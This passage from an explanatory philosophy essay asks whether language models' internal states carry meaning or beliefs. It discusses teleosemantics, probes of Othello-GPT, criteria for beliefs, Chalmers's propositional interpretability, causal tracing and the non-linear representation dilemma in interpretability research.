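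The condition about selection is harder to assess. Natural selection works on random mutations, while training changes the weights in whichever direction reduces the error. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter, because both processes favour something. The more serious question is whether the function of a model's states is to track the world or only to track words, since the first stage of training rewards a model only for predicting text.

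Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière call this the vector grounding problem, after Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding problem", the question of how symbols could mean something to a system itself and not only to the people who read them. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a vector has this kind of meaning if it carries information about something in the world and a process of selection gave it the function of carrying that information. They argue that some language models can meet both conditions, especially after training on people's ratings of their answers. If raters prefer true answers, training keeps some of the model's internal states because they track the facts.

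Learning to predict text might be enough to give a model's internal states meaning about the world, since knowing some physics helps to predict the next word in a physics textbook. But suppose that everything in the model's training text had placed Lyon in Spain. A state that grouped Lyon with Madrid would then have improved its predictions just as much as a state that groups Lyon with French cities does now. On Papineau's account, what a state means depends on what ensures success. If the goal is to match human writing, success depends on what people write, whether or not it is true. Training on human ratings helps only to the extent that the raters know the facts.

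Training on computer programs is different, because developers can run a program and reward the model if it passes a test. If a state helps the model sort a list, training keeps that state because the list was sorted, not because of anyone's opinion. Teleosemantics therefore gives the clearest support for meaning in states that training shaped through such results. The support is weaker for what a model has only read. There, it is unclear whether a state means "Lyon is in France" or "people write that Lyon is in France", just as it was unclear whether the frog's state means "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing".

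### Reading a game board from a network

Here the interpreters are actual people, who try to read the contents of a model's states from its activations. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with Othello-GPT, a model they trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". The training data didn't include the board or the rules, but the model learned to produce mostly legal moves.

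The researchers used probes, which are small programs that learn to predict some fact from a network's activations. For each position, they recorded the activations and whether a given square was black, white or empty, then trained a probe to predict the square's state from the activations. When tested on new positions, the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

This alone doesn't show that the network represents the board. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the activations might record only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules of Othello and worked out the board itself. So Li and colleagues edited the activations to correspond to a different board. The network then produced moves that suited the new board, which suggests that it had been using the information the probe found. Other researchers have since argued that the network uses thousands of narrow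 rules, instead of a few general ones, to get from the board to a move. This makes the network less like a human player, but those rules still start from the state of the board.

A state that represents something still might not be a belief. Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** On subjects the model knows well, the state mostly distinguishes true statements from false ones.
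- **Coherence:** If the state counts "Paris is in France" as true, it counts "Paris is not in France" as false.
- **Uniformity:** The same kind of state marks truth in geography, chemistry and every other subject, so researchers don't need a new probe for each.
- **Use:** The model relies on the state, so that changing it changes what the model does.

A probe can be accurate without meeting the other standards. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a model took a statement to be true, the probes often failed on statements containing "not". They may have picked up a feature that merely accompanied truth in their training examples. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the evidence on whether models have states that meet all these standards is inconclusive.

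### A log of thoughts

Knowing which concepts are active in a model isn't enough to know what it thinks. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* could be active because a model represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even when we know the whole proposition, we also need to know the model's attitude to it, since believing an earthquake has happened is very different from aiming to cause one. Chalmers therefore proposes that researchers aim for propositional interpretability, which means explaining a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions.

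The ideal result would be a thought log, a running list of these attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers regards this as a new version of Lewis's problem about Karl. A language model is easier to interpret than Karl in one respect, because researchers can know nearly everything about a network's weights and activations and can test what it would do in other circumstances, while nobody will ever know all the physical facts about a person.

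Existing methods produce only fragments of a log. In causal tracing, researchers disrupt a model's activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then restore the original activations one part at a time to see which part brings "Paris" back. They can also edit that part so that the model prints "Rome" instead. The edited model also prints advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But Chalmers reports that when given "Rome has a tower called", it doesn't print "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would connect the tower and the city in both directions, so the researchers seem to have changed something narrower than a belief.

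Both causal tracing and ordinary probes require researchers to choose a proposition in advance, so neither would reveal a thought that nobody had expected. A newer method, the activation oracle, partly solves this problem. It is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in English. The oracle is almost literally an interpreter, but its answers can be wrong, so they can't give the activations their content.

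Cappelen and Dever doubt that such methods could ever discover what a model thinks. Suppose researchers find the image that most strongly activates some part of a network, and conclude that this part detects dog snouts because the image looks like one. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels that the researchers interpreted as a snout. Similarly, if a pattern shaped like Argentina lit up in your brain whenever you thought about Aristotle, that wouldn't mean you were thinking about Argentina.

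A label does need a theory of content to support it. Chalmers agrees, and says that most such theories rely on what information a state carries, how the system uses it, or both. The Argentina pattern meets neither condition, because it doesn't vary with anything in Argentina or help you do anything there. Othello-GPT's states do vary with the board, and editing them changes the model's moves, so researchers who call them representations of the board are relying on more than a resemblance.

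### Any algorithm in any network

The researchers still have to decide how to translate between activations and contents. A linear probe can only multiply each activation by a fixed number, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. The first successful probes of Othello-GPT were more complicated, because linear ones were poor at telling black discs from white. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the problem was the choice of categories. Linear probes work well when they are trained to distinguish "mine" from "yours", meaning the discs of the player whose turn it is from those of the opponent.

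Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be. They studied a common method for testing whether a network carries out a certain algorithm. One of their tasks was to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right answer is "Juana". Here is a possible algorithm:

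1. Check whether the giver is the person named first or the person named second.
2. Print the name of the other person.

In the example, the giver is the person named second. To test whether a network works this way, we also run it on a sentence in which the giver is the person named first. We then replace the part of the network's state that supposedly stores the result of step 1 in the first run with the same part from the second run. If the network follows the algorithm, it should now treat Juana as the giver and print "Kristi". Researchers repeat this with many pairs of sentences and count how often the network's output matches the algorithm's.

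The relevant part of the state may not be a particular group of artificial neurons, so researchers use an alignment map, which converts the activations into a new set of numbers, some of which stand for the result of step 1. They swap those numbers and convert the full set back into activations. They train the map so that the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible.

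Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always lead to different internal states, and that every layer has, for each possible output, a state that would produce it. Roughly, each state then contains enough information to identify the input it came from. A sufficiently complicated map can use this information to compute the algorithm's output, then select a state that makes the network produce it.

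Their experiments went further than the proof, because they included networks that couldn't solve the task. They used versions of Pythia, a family of language models, with between 31 million and 410 million weights. Only the larger ones learned to complete the sentences. But with a complicated map, untrained models of every size, with random weights, matched the algorithm perfectly. On another task, comparing lists of numbers, a small random network matched an algorithm more than 80 per cent of the time when the maps were complicated.

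A network with random weights hasn't learned who gave what to whom, so the map must be supplying that information, as Hobbs's rulebook did. The result also resembles Putnam's argument about the rock, but these maps, unlike Putnam's, also cover what the network does when researchers alter its state. So a match that holds when the state is altered isn't enough to show that a network follows an algorithm.

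Two of the findings suggest how to tell a real match from a contrived one. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that had not appeared in the map's training, the match was poor, apparently because the map had learned facts about particular names rather than a general way of finding the giver. When they allowed only linear maps, the match was close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved roughly as the model got better at the task during training. We would expect this if a linear map can only find structure that training has put there.

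Nobody has shown that networks must store information linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't. Allowing only linear maps could therefore miss something real, but we will find whatever we look for if we allow any map at all. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. So in borderline cases, as with Dennett's patterns, the interpreter's preferences may affect which algorithm we say a network follows, but they don't make it reasonable to say that an untrained network understands sentences about mangoes.

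### Networks that agree

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that separately trained networks are becoming more alike. We would have no reason to expect this if meanings were only in the maps that researchers choose. Using photographs with captions, they checked whether the photographs that an image-trained network represented as most similar had captions that a language model also represented as similar. Better language models agreed more with the image networks. The method needs no trained map between the networks, because it compares only which items are close together in each.

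Huh and colleagues suggested that networks are converging on a shared representation of the world. The agreement was still modest, with a highest score of about 0.16 on a scale where 1 would be complete agreement. The networks might also be converging on our way of dividing up the world rather than the only possible way, because they learn from what people choose to photograph and write about, and those choices depend on human eyes and interests. This is plausible for colours, since a model trained only on our writing can learn that orange is closer to red than to blue.

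If the similarities between the networks came from a shared human source, that would weaken the claim that the networks have discovered how the world is in itself. It wouldn't show that their states mean nothing, since Alex also learned about quarks from other people. It also wouldn't make the similarities depend on who measures them.

Similar structure is not enough to determine what the states are about, however. Goldstein and Levinstein note that different sets of physical properties can stand in the same relations, as in our shifted interpretation of "Ann", "Ben" and "Cal". To choose between them, we need to know what causes a state or what the system does with it. Google's PaLM-E, for example, connects a language model to a robot arm. When someone asks for the potato chips, the arm can pick the right bag from the things on the counter. An interpreter who thinks the system takes "chips"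 to mean napkins will predict the wrong movement.
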